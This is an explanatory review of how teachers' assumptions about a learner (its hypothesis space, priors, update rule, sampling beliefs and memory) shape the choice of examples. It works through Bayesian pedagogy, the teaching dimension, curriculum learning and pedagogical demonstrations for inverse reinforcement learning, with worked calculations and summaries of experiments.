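# How teachers' assumptions about a learner shape their teaching, and what follows for machines that learn from people

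## What a teacher has to assume about a learner

Teaching means deliberately choosing examples, demonstrations or rewards to change what a learner believes or does. The learner can be a child, an adult, a robot or a piece of software (a program's "beliefs" are numbers that it stores and acts on). A teacher usually cannot see what a learner believes, so the teacher chooses based on a guess about what the learner thinks now, which possibilities it is considering and how it will change with experience. This guess is the teacher's *learner model*. Psychologists, education researchers, computer scientists and roboticists have all studied learner models, mostly for different reasons.

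*Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) describes two pupils who make opposite mistakes with fractions. One of them, asked for 1/5 × 2/5, answers 2/5. This pupil knows to keep a common denominator when adding, and does the same when multiplying. The other correctly answers 2/25, but adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms separately, so that 1/2 + 2/4 comes to 3/6 instead of 1. Both are learning the same material, but they need different examples. The first pupil needs to see multiplications, especially of fractions with equal denominators, where this pupil is most likely to make the mistake. The second already multiplies correctly and needs to see additions. A teacher who confuses the two will give each pupil correct examples that teach them almost nothing.

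### Five parts of a learner model

We can split a teacher's model of a learner into five parts: the answers the learner is considering, how probable it finds each one, how it changes after an example, why it thinks it is seeing these examples, and how much it can notice and remember. A teacher who gets four of these right can still fail because the fifth is wrong.

The *hypothesis space* is the set of possible answers a learner is considering. Ross and Andreas gave their simulated fraction pupils nine candidate procedures. Nobody can write out such a list for a person, and a teacher can easily assume that the learner is considering the same answers as the teacher. Suppose a baker is teaching a friend to tell when bread is done. The baker taps the bottom of each loaf and says whether it is ready. More loaves will not help the friend much, because the friend is thinking about colour and minutes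 in the oven and has never thought to listen. The same difficulty arises with robots, since a robot may describe a task using features that its teacher would never use. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) lists those features, along with the robot's starting beliefs, among the things a human teacher does not know.

A hypothesis's *prior* is how probable the learner finds it before the teaching starts. An American host writes "4/5" on an invitation, meaning 5 April, and sends it to a guest in London. The guest knows that Americans put the month first, so both readings are in the hypothesis space, but 4 May seems far more likely to the guest, who turns up a month late. A party on 25 April would have caused no trouble, because "4/25" has only one possible reading.

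A teacher also has to assume an *update rule*, the procedure by which a learner changes its beliefs or behaviour after an example or a reward. For example, someone might come home to a chewed shoe and scold the dog when it greets them at the door, assuming that the dog will connect the scolding with the shoe. If the scolding instead discourages whatever the dog did in the last few seconds, the dog learns not to come to the door.

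When the learner is a program, we can calculate this kind of mistake exactly. Suppose a program has to learn the slope of a straight line through the origin from a single point, and the true slope is 1. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, fits a line straight through the point, so any point on the true line except the origin will teach it the right slope. Ridge regression, a variant that pulls its estimates towards zero, would learn too small a slope from the same point. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the teacher allows for this pull by placing the point above the true line, at x = 1 and y = 2. A ridge learner with a pull of strength 1 then computes 2/(1 + 1) = 1, the right slope. The same point gives the wrong slope with any other strength of pull. At strength 2 the learner computes 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3, and least squares,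 which has no pull, gives 2.

Learners also have some idea of why they are seeing one example and not another. In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank imagine someone looking for the best coffee in Paris who watches three people buy a cup. The first is a tourist, who probably chose the café at random. The second is a neighbour far from home, who may have come specially or may just have been in a hurry. The third, another neighbour, catches the searcher's eye and nods at the coffee. All three did much the same thing, but the nod is the best evidence of good coffee because it was meant for the searcher. Teachers can also misjudge why learners think they are seeing an example. Early arithmetic problems are nearly always written as 2 + 1 = 3 and hardly ever as 3 = 2 + 1. The people who set them presumably consider the layout incidental, but children may sensibly treat it as part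 of the lesson and so get a wrong idea of what the equals sign means.

Finally, a teacher has to assume something about the limits of the learner's memory and attention. A local who gives a lost driver nine turns in a row assumes a memory that few drivers have, and someone demonstrating a knot may not notice that the learner is watching the wrong hand. *Teaching Randomized Learners with Feedback* (Balbach and Zeugmann, 2011) presents a formal model of a learner who stores a fixed number of examples and forgets the oldest when a new one arrives. Flashcard programs for vocabulary assume more gradual forgetting, in which the chance of recalling a word decays over time, and schedule their reviews accordingly.

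### Bayes' rule

Much of the research treats the learner as a Bayesian reasoner, meaning one that revises its beliefs by *Bayes' rule*. For a hypothesis h and some data d, the rule is:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ (the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′)

P(h) is the prior. P(d | h), the *likelihood*, is how probable the data would be if h were true. P(h | d), the *posterior*, is how probable the learner should find h after seeing the data. To calculate it, one multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The baker is worse off than the party host because a hypothesis the learner is not considering has a prior of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by, whereas enough evidence can make a hypothesis with a low prior probable.

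*Learning from others* gives the example of a box with two buttons, A and B, and a light. Bob presses both buttons at once and the light comes on. An onlooker considers four hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/4: A is enough to turn on the light, B is enough, it takes both, or neither button does anything. Suppose first that Bob was pressing at random and was equally likely to press nothing, A, B or both. The likelihood of what happened is then 1/4 under each of the first three hypotheses and zero under the last, so the onlooker gives each of the first three a probability of 1/3. Now suppose that Bob knows how the box works and wants the light on. If it takes both buttons, he has to press both, so the likelihood is 1. If A is enough, he could have pressed A or both, so the likelihood is 1/2, and the same goes for B. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which rescale to 1/2, 1/4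 and 1/4. The event and the priors are the same as before, but the onlooker now favours the hypothesis that it takes both buttons.

The learner's belief about how its examples are chosen affects the likelihood it assigns to them. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes two simple versions of this belief. Under *weak sampling*, someone picks an object at random and reports whether it fits the concept. Under *strong sampling*, someone picks at random from the objects that fit. Suppose a room holds 20 objects, including five animals, two of which are cats. A speaker points to a cat and calls it by an unfamiliar word. Under weak sampling, the likelihood is 1/20 whether the word means "cat" or "animal", so the example favors neither meaning. Under strong sampling, it is 1/2 for "cat" and 1/5 for "animal", so the example favors "cat".

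### The softmax choice rule

People do not always choose the best option, and a model of a teacher has to allow for that. Such models usually use the *softmax* choice rule, which makes better options more probable but none of them certain. Each option gets a weight equal to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of β times the option's value, and its probability is that weight divided by the total of all the weights. β sets how strongly the choice favours better options. If two options are worth 1 and 0, the teacher picks the better one half the time when β is 0, about 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 5.

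Some papers instead raise a score to a power, which is equivalent if the value is the logarithm of the score. Suppose that A alone works the light on Bob's box, and Bob wants to teach this to the onlooker. The score is the probability the onlooker gives the truth after watching Bob, which is 1 if he presses only A and 1/3 if he presses both. With a power of 1, Bob chooses in proportion to those scores and presses only A three times in four. With a power of 2, the scores become 1 and 1/9, and he presses only A nine times in ten.

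Another reason to model teachers this way is that, as Shafto and colleagues point out, always giving the single best example is ideal only for a teacher who knows the learner's hypothesis space, prior and likelihood perfectly. A teacher who has some of this wrong does better with a softer choice, which favors the best example but sometimes gives others. The parameter that sets how soft the choice is can therefore reflect either carelessness or sensible caution, and a good fit between the formula and people's choices doesn't show which.

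### States, actions, rewards and policies

Some lessons teach a learner what to do, and researchers describe these using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) presents a video game, Sophie's Kitchen, that is simple enough to illustrate these terms. In it, a simulated robot called Sophie has to learn to bake a cake.

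A *state* is a full description of the situation, including where Sophie, the flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and tray are and what condition the bowl and tray are in. The game has about 10,000 states. An *action* is something Sophie can do in a given state, such as picking up the spoon, and each state offers between two and seven of them. A *reward* is a number the program receives as a measure of how well things are going. Putting the eggs in the oven, for instance, brings a reward of −1 and ends the attempt. The *reward function* is the rule for rating how good each state or action is, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

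Sophie's program estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and it chooses among the actions with the highest estimates. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.75, so a reward two steps away counts for a little over half its value. The human teacher can send any reward from −1 to 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse.

The five parts of a learner model also apply in this setting, though not equally to every program. A program that learns from demonstrations may search a hypothesis space of possible reward functions for the one that best explains what the demonstrator did. Sophie's program only raises and lowers estimates and has no such hypotheses, so a teacher mostly needs to know its update rule.

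### Where the subject comes from

Tutors have to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, and computer tutoring systems need an explicit model of the student for the same purpose. Experts are often bad at this because people who know something find it hard to reason as if they did not. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this problem the *curse of knowledge* in 1989.

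Computer scientists came to the study of teaching from machine learning theory. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, and, independently, Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many well-chosen examples a teacher needs to rule out all but one answer. Goldman and Kearns assumed almost nothing about the learner except that its answer agrees with every example so far. They assumed so little because a teacher and learner who can agree on a scheme in advance can use the choice of examples as a code for the answer, which makes the problem trivial.

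But Balbach and Zeugmann showed that assuming so little causes problems. In that theory, a teacher gains nothing from seeing the learner's current guess, because the teacher cannot predict the next guess from it. Limiting the learner's memory can also make teaching impossible, not just harder as one would expect. To address these problems, they made a stronger assumption, that the learner picks at random among the answers that fit the examples it remembers. Later work on "machine teaching" often gives the teacher full knowledge of the learner's algorithm. Zhu and colleagues place this at one end of a scale. At the other end, the teacher knows nothing about the algorithm and can only try out examples and see how well the learner does.

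The current line of work in psychology starts in 2008, when Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman proposed a Bayesian model in which teacher and learner each reason about the other. The model implies that teaching helps less when the teacher is wrong about what the learner believes, needs or wants. Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) start from this model in *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning and Theory of Mind*. They add a failure that they think is more common and less studied, in which the teacher acts automatically, without any *mentalizing* (inferring what another mind knows, wants or believes).

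By 2006, several groups had let people train robots and game characters by giving them rewards. Thomaz and colleagues objected that in most of this work, researchers treated a person's reward like any other signal from the environment and assumed that people would give rewards in the way the algorithm was designed to use.

### The teacher's model of the learner and the learner's model of the teacher

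The guesses discussed so far have mostly been the teacher's, but the learner may also have a model of the teacher. It is important to distinguish the two models because either can be wrong while the other is right.

A *literal learner* treats examples as ordinary data or ordinary behaviour. The onlooker is a literal learner if he thinks that Bob is pressing at random or simply wants the light on. A *pedagogic teacher* chooses examples for their effect on the learner's beliefs, and a *pragmatic learner* assumes that its teacher does so and asks why the teacher chose this example. If the onlooker takes Bob to be teaching, he can use the earlier calculation to interpret Bob's choice. If A alone were sufficient, Bob would have pressed both buttons only one time in four, and the same is true for B. If both were necessary, he would certainly have pressed both. Bayes' rule now gives "both" a probability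 of 2/3, up from 1/2, and this rises to 1 if teacher and learner go on reasoning about each other in this way.

Most machine learners are literal. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) argues that current algorithms typically assume nobody chose their data to be informative, so they cannot take full advantage of a good teacher. A machine that models its teacher can sometimes even correct for the teacher's wrong assumptions about it. In the ridge regression example, the teacher expected a pull of strength 1, but the program had a pull of strength 2 and learned a slope of 2/3. If the program also has the strength the teacher expected, it can calculate that the teacher chose the point (1, 2) to convey a slope of 1. It then replaces that point with (1, 3), which a better-informed teacher would have given, and its own rule returns the intended slope, 3/(1 + 2) = 1.

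A learner can also go wrong by assuming that someone is teaching when they aren't. This is a form of *misspecification*, a learner's use of a wrong model of its teacher. If Bob was only fiddling with the box, an onlooker who took it for a lesson is now certain that the light needs both buttons, though the evidence justified a probability of only 1/3. According to *Pedagogical learning*, a mislabelled example could also be especially damaging to a learner that expects its teacher to be helpful.

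## How an assumed learner determines which examples are best

A teacher with a model of the learner can work out, for each example, how strongly that learner would believe the truth after seeing it, then pick one that scores well. Shafto and colleagues turned this idea into two equations, one for a pedagogic teacher and one for a pragmatic learner, and tested both on people.

### The teacher's rule and the learner's rule

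The teacher's rule is:

T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

h is the hypothesis the teacher wants to convey, and d is an example or a set of examples. L(h | d) is the probability the learner assigns to h after seeing d, and T(d | h) is the probability that the teacher chooses d. ∝ means "in proportion to", so the teacher calculates the right-hand side for every available d, then rescales the values to add up to 1. As with Bob's box, a higher power α makes the teacher choose the best example more often. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 for all their predictions instead of adjusting it to fit people's behavior.

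The learner's rule is Bayes' rule, with T(d | h) as the likelihood. The teacher's rule and the learner's rule each depend on the other's output, so the calculation uses a literal learner as its starting point.

Suppose that a learner has to work out which numbers belong to a set. The learner knows that the answer is {1}, {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3}, finds all three equally likely, and is about to see one member. The truth is {1, 2}, so the teacher can show either 1 or 2. If the learner thinks that somebody draws members at random from the set (strong sampling), a 1 has a likelihood of 1 under {1}, 1/2 under {1, 2} and 1/3 under {1, 2, 3}. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs:

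| The learner sees | Belief in {1} | Belief in {1, 2} | Belief in {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 |
| 2 | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The teacher compares 3/11 with 3/5 and, with a power of 1, shows 2 with probability (3/5) ÷ (3/5 + 3/11), or about 0.69. A learner who only checks which sets contain the number (weak sampling) gives {1, 2} a probability of 1/3 after a 1 and 1/2 after a 2, so the teacher shows 2 with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.60. Showing 1 works less well with the first learner, who would take it as evidence for {1}.

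A different hypothesis space can reverse the teacher's choice. If the first learner were considering {2} instead of {1}, the teacher would show 1, rather than 2, with probability 0.69. So 2 is a good example of {1, 2} only for a learner who might otherwise think the set is {1}.

A pragmatic learner can take the reasoning further. A teacher of {1, 2} shows 2 with probability 0.69, but a teacher of {1, 2, 3} would show it with probability 0.25, because 3 is usually a better choice. A learner who knows this and sees a 2 gives {1, 2} a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.60. A teacher who expects that response shows 2 with probability 0.77, which rises to 0.82 after one more round and approaches 1 as the rounds continue. In the limit, the example 1 stands for {1}, 2 for {1, 2} and 3 for {1, 2, 3}. This is a *fixed point*, where further rounds change nothing because the teacher's rule and the learner's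 rule are each right given the other. The model predicts this result, though Shafto and colleagues add that people might arrive at the same answers without reasoning through any rounds.

Some problems have more than one fixed point. If two examples are both true of two hypotheses, a teacher and learner could use the first example for the first hypothesis and the second for the second, or the reverse. Either convention would work as long as both used it. Which fixed point the calculation reaches depends on where it starts. Shafto and colleagues start from random sampling, which favours neither convention. They use weak sampling where the teacher can also show things outside the concept, and strong sampling where the teacher cannot. In the numbers example, both starting points lead to the same fixed point.

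### Rectangles, line lengths and causes

In the first experiment, eighteen students saw a rectangle on a square board and clicked on two points to help a learner find it. The computer marked each point as inside or outside the rectangle. The model predicts that two inside points will go in opposite corners. A learner who expects corners should guess the smallest rectangle that holds both points, so the teacher should mark the corners. Outside points should go just beyond the edge, where they rule out the most alternatives. Random sampling would scatter both kinds evenly. After adjusting for area, the researchers found 87 per cent of the inside points in the corners and 97 per cent of the outside points in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle.

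The same students then played the learner, as did 26 others who had not taught. Both groups believed that a teacher had chosen the points they saw. Given two points inside the rectangle, both groups drew rectangles with those points in the corners. Given one point inside and one outside, only the students who had taught put the inside point in a corner. A third group of 29 had no teacher and picked the points themselves. They showed none of these patterns, but they were not judging the same evidence as the other groups.

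The second experiment avoided that problem. It used a *prototype* concept, a category with typical and less typical members. Here the members were lines whose lengths clustered around 14.5 millimetres. Twenty-eight people looked at 27 lines and chose three to teach someone else how the lengths were distributed. Three random lines would usually all be of middling length. The model predicts that teachers will tend to choose one short, one middling and one long line, which show both the centre and the spread, and nearly half of them did. Overall, the model fitted their choices far better than random sampling did.

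The researchers then showed sets of three lines to 84 new people and asked which other lines belonged to the category. Some people saw lines a teacher had chosen, and others saw random lines. The researchers told half of each group that a teacher had chosen the lines and the other half that the lines were random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines defined the category more narrowly, and those who believed this about random lines defined it most narrowly. Random lines tend to span a small range, and these learners apparently thought the teacher meant that range to show the category's limits. The model also predicts this error.

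In the third experiment, 30 students taught which of three made-up variables caused which by choosing two demonstrations, each switching on one variable. The model ranks switching on A and then B highest both when A and B each cause C and when A causes B and B causes C. When A causes both B and C, no pair of demonstrations can identify the structure, and the model ranks switching on A twice highest. The model's predictions correlated with the students' choices at between 0.94 and 0.97 for each structure, but each correlation is based on only six possible pairs.

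That last case also shows what a learner can gain from asking why the teacher chose an example. Suppose a teacher switches on A twice, and both times B and C come on. A chain from A to B to C would explain this as well as a common cause, but someone teaching the chain would probably have switched on B to show the second link. Learners who believed they had a teacher leaned towards the common cause. When the results included a surprise, such as a missing effect, only learners who had first been teachers made the predicted inference. Shafto and colleagues suggest that these learners remembered which examples suit which concept and so had less to work out.

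The model outperformed random sampling with all three kinds of concept, but random sampling is a weak baseline. None of the experiments compared the model with a simple rule such as "mark the corners", which would lead teachers to many of the same choices without their having to think about a learner. Nobody taught a real partner either, so the experiments could not show whether teachers adjust to a particular person.

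### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns assumed that the learner may hold any hypothesis that fits the examples, and they measured the difficulty of teaching by the *teaching dimension*. For one hypothesis, this is the smallest number of examples that rules out all the others, and for a hypothesis space it is the largest such number among its members.

A fairground ride might admit everyone above a certain height, measured in whole centimetres. A teacher can convey the rule with two examples, a person of 119 centimetres who is turned away and a person of 120 centimetres who gets on, so its teaching dimension is 2. The lecture slides *A Computational Teaching Theory* compare this with learning without a teacher. A learner who sees n random people can expect an error of about 1/n, while one who chooses which heights to ask about can halve the uncertainty with each question and reduce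 the error to about 1/2^n. With a teacher, two examples are enough however finely height is measured.

A small change to the hypothesis space can greatly change how many examples a teacher needs. Suppose that a box holds 100 light bulbs and the learner thinks that at most one is faulty. To teach that they all work, the teacher has to test all 100, because after 99 the learner can still suspect the last. If the learner knows that exactly one bulb is faulty, showing that bulb is enough. The second learner considers only one fewer hypothesis, but the teaching dimension falls from 100 to 1. Goldman and Kearns proved that removing one hypothesis lowers the teaching dimension to 1 in every hypothesis space where the hardest hypothesis takes as many examples as there are alternatives to it.

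A teacher who can assume more about the learner also needs fewer examples. If the learner might choose any consistent answer, a teacher who can show only members can never teach {1, 2}, since {1, 2, 3} always remains possible. The teacher would have to show that 2 is in the set and that 3 is not. But if the learner picks the smallest set that fits, showing 2 is enough. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, when a learner ranks hypotheses in this way, the teacher needs to rule out only the other hypotheses that the learner ranks at least as high as the true one.

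A pragmatic learner also needs fewer examples in the rectangle game. Goldman and Kearns proved that teaching a rectangle on a grid takes six examples, two at opposite corners and four just outside, one for each side. The four outside points rule out bigger rectangles. A pragmatic learner who expects the teacher to mark the corners would not choose a bigger rectangle anyway, so the two corner points are enough.

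A similar gap appears with rules that require certain yes-or-no features to have particular values, such as "red, and not striped". Goldman and Kearns showed that when r of the n features matter, the hardest case takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if that is smaller. With 20 features, five of them relevant, the teacher needs seven examples. Two are positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature, and each of the other five shows that one of the relevant features matters. A learner who trusts the teacher to have varied everything irrelevant does not need those five. In the theory of cooperative teaching developed by Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), two examples are enough for any such rule, however many features there are.

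Learners may also prefer guesses close to their current one. Chen and colleagues studied a learner that, when an example contradicts its current guess, moves to a nearby guess that fits. The best next example for such a learner depends on its current guess, so a teacher who can see each guess may need far fewer examples than one who must plan the whole lesson in advance. If the learner's ranking of possible guesses never changes, both teachers need the same number of examples.

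### Starting with clear cases

To teach a threshold with the fewest examples, a teacher should start right next to the boundary. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) tested whether people do this. Each of 31 participants arranged photographs of things like food, furniture and animals along a ruler by how easily one could pick them up with one hand, and labelled each "graspable" or "not graspable". Each participant then taught the idea to a humanlike robot by holding up cards and telling it the labels, using as few cards as seemed necessary. The participants did not know that the robot was only following movement with its gaze and was not learning.

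Nobody started near the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with another object. The participants used about eight cards on average, though two would have been enough in theory. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

Khan and colleagues explain this by supposing that the teachers had a different learner in mind. The teaching dimension is 2 only if the learner already knows which scale matters. A robot that has never heard the word "graspable" might think it refers to colour, price, or whether the thing is alive. The learner in their model considers many features, and each of its hypotheses is a threshold on one of them. It picks at random among the hypotheses that fit the examples so far, and the teacher tries to minimise the learner's expected errors after each pair of examples.

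Put the relevant feature on a scale from 0 to 1, with the true threshold at 1/2. The teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative example at b, so any threshold between b and a still fits. On each irrelevant feature, the two objects also differ by some amount that the teacher has not planned, and thresholds in that gap fit as well. Call the total width of those gaps c. A hypothesis about an irrelevant feature gets half of all new objects wrong, and a threshold at θ on the relevant feature gets a fraction |θ − 1/2| wrong. Averaging over everything that still fits gives the learner's expected error:

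R = ((1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c) ÷ (2 × (a − b + c))

With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the error falls toward 0 as a and b approach the boundary. With nine irrelevant features, c is 3 on average. Two examples right at the boundary then leave an error of 1/2, the same as guessing, because nearly all the hypotheses that fit the examples concern the wrong feature. Two examples at the far ends leave an error of 3.5/8, or about 0.44. Many imprecise thresholds on the right feature fit these examples, so the learner is more likely to pick one of them. The best positions are 0.94 and 0.06, almost at the ends.

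Irrelevant features drop out quickly as examples accumulate, because a feature like colour is unlikely to keep separating the positive examples from the negative ones by chance. As c falls, the best examples move inwards. With the typical values of c for nine irrelevant features, the second pair should be at about 0.82 and 0.18 and the third at about 0.70 and 0.30. This progression from easy examples to hard ones is called *curriculum learning*. An earlier study suggests that it can help real learners. Japanese listeners learned to tell the English sounds r and l apart better when they heard exaggerated versions first.

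The model matches the general pattern of only the 14 of 31 teachers who worked inwards from both ends of the scale. It does not explain why another 14 went along the scale in one direction or why three showed only graspable objects. Khan and colleagues also devised their explanation after seeing the results, and did not measure what the teachers believed about the robot. A teacher could start with clear cases simply because that is how people usually explain things.

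They proposed testing this with objects that have no irrelevant features. People should then start at the boundary. The rectangle game comes fairly close to this test, since only a point's position matters, and people did put their outside points right next to the edge. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Teachers also have reason to avoid examples near the boundary if the learner sees or judges imprecisely. In experiments by Avrahami and colleagues (1997), people taught categories of semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Neighbouring semicircles were hard to tell apart, and the teachers preferred examples well away from the boundary. When Shafto and colleagues gave the learner in their model similarly imprecise perception, the model's predictions also shifted towards examples far from the boundary,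 though they did not match the teachers' choices exactly.

### Simple examples and false ones

A teacher's assumptions about how a learner processes an example can matter even when the teacher can give only one. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach patterns of beads. In each of 18 imaginary villages, a necklace would sell only if it contained three particular motifs, each two or three beads long. The teacher knew the motifs and, for each village, made one necklace of ten beads in two colours, from which a learner had to work them out. Teachers earned a bonus if learners did well.

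If 0 and 1 stand for the colours and the motifs are 000, 11 and 001, the necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three. The first necklace fits 13 wrong sets of motifs, while the second fits 46. The model of Shafto and colleagues therefore favours the first, which also looks simpler. Ham and colleagues compared this model with strong sampling, in which the teacher is equally likely to make any necklace that contains the motifs. The teaching model fitted people's choices better, and it reproduced their preference for simple necklaces even though it includes no rule favouring them.

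But people's necklaces were even simpler than the model's. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, the model tended to choose 1000000101, whereas people were more likely to make 0010010100, which spells out the three motifs in order from the left. The model that best fitted people's necklaces combined the original reasoning about the learner with a preference for listing the motifs from left to right. Neither this preference nor a preference for simplicity fitted as well without that reasoning.

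The teachers may have expected learners to read a necklace like a line of text. But they also had to type the beads in from left to right, with the motifs displayed above, so some may have been copying the motifs in order. The model's fit does not distinguish between these explanations.

Learners benefited from the human necklaces. Another 295 people saw necklaces made by human teachers, by the teaching model and by strong sampling, without knowing which was which. They identified the most motifs from the human necklaces and the fewest from strong sampling. When they made new necklaces, again only the human examples gave a clear advantage, and the model's examples were no better than those from strong sampling. The task was hard. On average, people recovered about one motif in three, and an ideal learner who assumed strong sampling would have done only slightly better.

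The examples so far have all been true, but teachers sometimes start with false ones. Physics teachers start with Newton's mechanics, which fails at very high speeds, and chemistry teachers start with pictures of the atom that they will later replace. The model of Shafto and colleagues cannot recommend this, because it gives a false example a probability of zero at the start, and further reasoning cannot raise it. In *Rational Teachers Should ‘Lie’ to Bounded Students*, Ham, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) worked out what would have to change for a model to recommend false examples.

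They made two changes. First, they graded mistakes by how much harm they do, where the older model looks only at how strongly the learner believes the truth. Second, they let the teacher use some examples much more often than others, with no fixed quota for each. The teacher then minimises:

λ × (the expected cost of the learner's mistakes) + (the average amount by which the learner has to revise its beliefs)

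A small λ represents a learner who can revise its beliefs only a little, and a large λ represents one with capacity to spare.

Their example is the geometry of space, which might be flat, curved like a ball, or a general mixture of kinds. The teacher can tell the learner that the angles of a triangle add up to exactly 180 degrees, more than 180, or less than 180. When λ is large, the teacher makes only true statements. When λ is small, the teacher says "180 degrees" in all three cases, even though this is false when space is curved like a ball. At values in between, the teacher says "more than 180 degrees" more often for both kinds of space that are not flat. When the researchers tried each of their two changes separately, neither was enough to make the teacher choose a false statement.

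The outcome depends heavily on the penalties the researchers assigned to false beliefs. Wrongly believing space to be flat has a penalty of 0.5, while believing it to be curved or mixed when it is flat has a penalty of 2. Averaged over the three possible truths, the penalty is about 0.33 for believing space is flat, 0.87 for curved and 1.33 for mixed. So if the teacher says the same thing whatever the truth is, "180 degrees" does the least harm on average. This strategy suits a learner who takes the statement at face value, because a learner who knew the teacher would say it regardless would learn nothing from it. The study used only simulations and did not compare its models with the choices of real teachers.

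## Teaching by demonstration when the learner is watching

A demonstration usually has to get something done as well as teach, unlike points a teacher marks on a board. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone who only wants dinner cooks it as efficiently as possible without contaminating the other food. With a beginner watching, the same cook might deliberately wash their hands in full view to show that raw meat must not touch anything else.

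Someone watching a person wash their hands can infer, without being told, what that person wants or wants to avoid. Some programs learn in the same way, using *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer a reward function from a person's behaviour. Like most machine learners, these programs are usually literal.

### Choosing a path for what it will suggest

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that knows walking on the pavement is allowed and watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is too. Someone who is merely walking takes the grass and the pavement equally often if grass is allowed, and always takes the pavement if it is forbidden.

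Suppose the robot is a literal learner and starts with even odds that grass is allowed. If it sees the person on the grass, it concludes that grass is allowed. If it sees them on the pavement, the likelihood is 1/2 under "allowed" and 1 under "forbidden", so the probability of "allowed" falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A teacher who wants to show that grass is allowed therefore weights the grass at 1 and the pavement at 1/3. The teacher takes the grass with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 with a power of 1, and 0.9 with a power of 2. Prohibitions are harder to show, because a teacher who wants to convey that grass is forbidden can only take the pavement, as any walker would, and this leaves the robot only two-thirds sure.

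The model in *Showing versus Doing* applies this reasoning to whole paths. It has three parts, where j is a path and R is a reward function:

- Doing(j | R) is the probability that someone who only wants the reward takes path j. At each step, the model applies the softmax rule to the total reward that would follow each action, then multiplies the probabilities of the steps together.
- Observing(R | j) ∝ Doing(j | R) × P(R) is Bayes' rule for an observer who assumes that the person is only doing the task.
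- Showing(j | R) ∝ Observing(R | j)^α is the teacher's rule, with paths as the examples.

So the demonstrator reasons about an observer who assumes that the person acting isn't thinking about an observer. The reasoning could go on for more rounds, as in the numbers example, but this model of the demonstrator stops here.

### Goals and coloured tiles

Ho and colleagues first tested the model with 59 people who moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal to earn a bonus. Others had to show a partner where the goal was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. When the goal was up and to the right, the model favoured going up first, because going right first looked like heading for another goal in the lower right corner. For two of the goals, people who were showing a partner took the clearer route 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with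 1.05 times for those who only had to reach the goal.

Both routes end at the goal, but the choice between them matters in the model because the observer allows for mistakes. Suppose that someone heading for the upper goal takes each route 45 times in 100. Someone heading for the lower goal ends up at the upper one by mistake four times in 100 by going right first, and once in 100 by going up first. If the observer starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely, the upper goal gets a probability of 45/49, or 0.92, after the route that goes right first, and 45/46, or 0.98, after the route that goes up first. This difference gives a teacher only a weak reason to go up first. With a power of 1, a teacher choosing between these two routes would go up first 52 per cent of the time. People may also have wanted their partner to recognise the goal before they reached it, which the model leaves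 out.

The showing group also zigzagged more on the way to the lower right goal, on 0.83 trials per person compared with 0.26. The model had not predicted this, but Ho and colleagues noticed it afterwards and suggest that people were trying to look as if they were heading straight for the goal.

The second experiment used a grid with white tiles, which were always safe, and a yellow goal worth 10 points. Three other tile colours, orange, purple and cyan, could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. After practising with all eight, 58 people crossed the grid once under each, knowing which colours were safe. Half only collected points, each worth two cents. The other half also knew that someone would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus. The different grid is important because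 on the same grid the observer could copy the path without learning anything about the colours.

People who were only doing the task went straight to the goal. Those who were showing visited a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. They also looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They returned to tiles they had already visited an average of 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. There was no penalty for extra steps, and both groups earned about the same from their own moves.

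Looping makes sense if the observer thinks that people sometimes make mistakes. It would be pointless in the grass example, where one step on the grass settles the question. But suppose the observer expects someone to step onto an orange tile half the time if orange is safe and one time in ten if it is dangerous. Each step onto orange then multiplies the odds that orange is safe by five. Starting from 1/2, the probability rises to 0.83 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.99 after three. A demonstrator who can get back to the starting tile without suggesting anything false therefore gains from going round again, though less each time.

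These paths were also better for teaching. Ho and colleagues found that a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that people are only doing the task, recovered the true rewards more accurately from the showing group's paths. In a follow-up, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), Ho, Littman and colleagues showed each of the 464 recorded paths to four new people and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high for paths from the showing group. Telling half of the observers that their partner was trying to show them the colours had a smaller effect, raising the odds by a factor of 1.14.

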